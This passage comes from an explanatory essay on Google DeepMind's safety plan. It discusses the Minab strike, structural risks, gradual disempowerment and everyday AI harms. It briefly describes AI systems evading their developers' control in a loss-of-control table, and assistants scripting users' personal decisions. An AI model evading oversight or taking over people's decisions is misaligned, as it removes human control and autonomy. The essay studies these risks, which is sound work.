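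The scientists' warning also changed how the plan would classify an accident with mirror life. An AI system that had learned of the warning and created mirror bacteria anyway would be either misaligned or misused. The plan therefore covers mirror life, but it may not cover the next such technology if its danger is not yet known. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would be stronger if it covered AI scientists who invent technologies that favour attackers over defenders.

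### Military use and the Minab strike

The other setting is military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition may push armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. A strike on an Iranian school in 2026 may be an example, but AI's role in it has not been established.

On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites reports of 150 to 175 deaths, including at least 123 children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*.

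American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. The most detailed account of the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which cites officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, is therefore an overstatement, because reliance on AI was only one of the four causes. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target.

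Others dispute or doubt that AI was responsible. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. That leaves open how much that person relied on Maven. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026).

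An official account could settle some of this. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

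If Maven did recommend the site because its data was out of date, it made the same kind of mistake as the joke at the funeral, because it lacked a crucial fact about its surroundings. If officers approved a recommendation they should have checked, human error also contributed. Zvi points out that the four areas have no obvious place for a case where a person means no harm and the AI does what the person wants, but the person is wrong. If the staffing cuts left too few people to check targets, the cause was partly structural. The plan would not cover any of these causes.

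The strike would probably not count as severe harm either, since wars regularly kill that many civilians. But it happened under the conditions that worry Shah and colleagues. According to Newsweek, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Even ten minutes of human checking for each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, so seven people would have to work nonstop to finish in a day. An army could provide that many people, but the company that supplies the AI can't make that decision for it.

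### Why does the plan leave out structural risks?

Structural risks develop slowly enough, at least in principle, for people to respond. Shah and colleagues give a varied list:

- AI companions could draw people away from real relationships.
- Surveillance could help dictatorships stay in power indefinitely.
- If everyone asked the same assistant for moral advice, society's values could stop developing.
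- AI could make it easier for countries to attack one another and deny it.

Shah and colleagues note that some of these problems may not amount to severe harm.

The plan leaves out the whole group because each problem tends to need its own remedy. A law that limits surveillance, for example, wouldn't help people who prefer a chatbot to their friends. Many of the remedies also require new norms or institutions, which a single AI company can't create, and people may disagree about what would count as a solution. Zvi finds the omission understandable and thinks Google can't solve such problems on its own.

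The exclusion leaves out part of the danger of losing control over AI, which Shah and colleagues take very seriously in the rest of the plan. The *International AI Safety Report* treats loss of control as one subject with three forms, but Shah and colleagues assign each form to a different risk area because each needs different countermeasures.

| Form of loss of control | Example | Risk area | Does the plan cover it? |
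|---|---|---|---|
| Active and intentional | Someone instructs an AI to escape human control | Misuse | Yes |
| Active and unintentional | An AI evades its developer's control to pursue a goal of its own | Misalignment | Yes |
| Passive | People hand over more and more decisions until they can't take them back | Structural risk | No |

### How could people lose control without an incident?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that passive loss of control could end in catastrophe. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they can't function without people.

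Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the total. Companies pay people, who spend much of the money on things they want. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people need.

States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies with states funded by oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens. An automated police force would also never refuse an order to fire on protesters. In culture, an idea that badly harms its followers tends to die out with them. This limit on harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves.

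People might try to use one of these systems to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. By the end, people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to get food and energy.

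This can happen without any AI seeking power. A company might replace its accountants with AI because its competitors have, and a ministry might let AI draft its regulations because the drafts are better. Each system does what its user wants, so even eliminating all misuse and misalignment would not prevent the outcome.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose power for assuming that AI progress will be uninterrupted. A war, a financial crisis or a public backlash could interrupt it. Another weakness is that Kulveit and colleagues reason mainly from incentives, and they acknowledge that researchers still need ways to measure how much influence people have lost.

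One of them, David Duvenaud, told 80,000 Hours that human control over states is already very weak in many ways. If so, people have less influence to lose than the argument suggests, but they are also less able to stop the process.

### Does gradual disempowerment belong in the plan?

The severity of permanent disempowerment is a good reason to include it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as a loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way of ever regaining it. People could be numerous and prosperous and still meet that definition. Such an outcome would be close to an existential risk, although it might never involve the "incident" that the definition of severe harm requires.

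The plan's assumption that there will be time to respond is less convincing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses gradual disempowerment in military systems and raises the concern that small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. Suppose the share of important decisions that people make themselves falls by 3% a year. After 20 years it would be down to 54% of its original level, although no single year would have looked alarming. Twenty years is enough time only if people notice the trend and can agree to reverse it while their competitors keep automating.

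How much one developer could do is also debatable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) supports the exclusion. It describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event, and places much of the remedy outside the AI company, in how society adopts AI and meets people's economic needs.

An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, took the opposite view. This expert held the developers of general-purpose AI "primarily responsible" for protecting human autonomy, because they choose the design and objectives that everyone else has to work with. This opinion doesn't represent the group.

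Evidence from real conversations suggests that developers can do something about AI assistants disempowering their users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first systematic large-scale study of this potential disempowerment, found cases where assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the users' values. Some users appeared to follow the scripts word for word, and some treated the AI as an authority. Potentially disempowering conversations also became more common over time in the study's feedback data, but the study could not determine why.

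A developer can measure such patterns and train its assistant to help people think through a decision instead of making it for them. This doesn't require a new institution, but it may require some agreement among companies, because users who want a ready answer can switch to another assistant.

Zvi identifies a related gap in the four areas. Suppose one person gradually lets an AI make every decision and ends up worse off. Nobody has misused the AI, and it may not have been misaligned or mistaken. Shah and colleagues would class this as a structural risk, but Zvi thinks that label misses something when only one person and one AI are involved. The plan's reasons for excluding structural risks apply less well to cases like this than to changes to taxes or elections, because the developer designs the product that the person relies on.

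### Can alignment methods help with structural risks?

Shah and colleagues answer that much of their technical work will help governments with the risks the plan leaves out. If developers can train a model to pursue any goal they choose, regulators can set requirements that are hard to express as exact rules. For example, a law might require an AI adviser to respect its user's judgement. Without good alignment methods, a company couldn't reliably make its model comply.

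This helps, but someone still has to pass the law and get other countries to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Zvi also considers alignment necessary but not sufficient. He compares the remaining problem to pollution, where many harms that each seem negligible can add up to a disaster.

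In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, Rohin Shah said he expects alignment research to keep pace with faster AI progress, but governance may not. He said governance takes different skills, and he suspects that the people who do it will be less willing to use AI. Speeding up governance would be one of his top two choices if he had to change careers. If he is right, faster AI progress would allow the least time to address the risks that the plan leaves to others.

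### What about bias, fraud and job loss?

The most familiar harms of AI also mostly fall outside the plan, though for different reasons. A biased lending system is an example of misalignment, and a criminal's use of AI for fraud is an example of misuse. The plan covers both causes, but a typical case of biased lending or fraud is far too small to count as severe harm. Shah and colleagues note that most publicly known misuse in early 2025 involved manipulating information, for example by impersonating someone in a scam call. Large-scale job loss could do enormous damage, but the plan leaves it out because it would be a structural risk.

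Google deals with some of these harms through other policies. Its AI Principles, revised in February 2025, commit it to avoiding unfair bias, and its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids the use of its AI for fraud and scams. Rohin Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind also tests every model before launch for present-day harms, such as inciting violence or helping someone write a suicide note, and will not launch a model if the results are bad enough. Job loss is harder to address with such rules and tests because a customer who replaces workers with AI is using the product as intended.

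Some critics worry that talk of future catastrophes draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers argued this in March 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that less severe risks matter too. A separate plan for rare disasters doesn't have to reduce work on bias or fraud, just as a city can build flood defences and still work on road safety.

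Inside a company, however, the two kinds of work can compete. Rohin Shah says AI companies can make only a few safety improvements at a time, because any change to a model like Gemini can unexpectedly affect a hundred other requirements. If engineers have time for only one change before a release, they may have to choose between a protection against bioweapons and one against scams.
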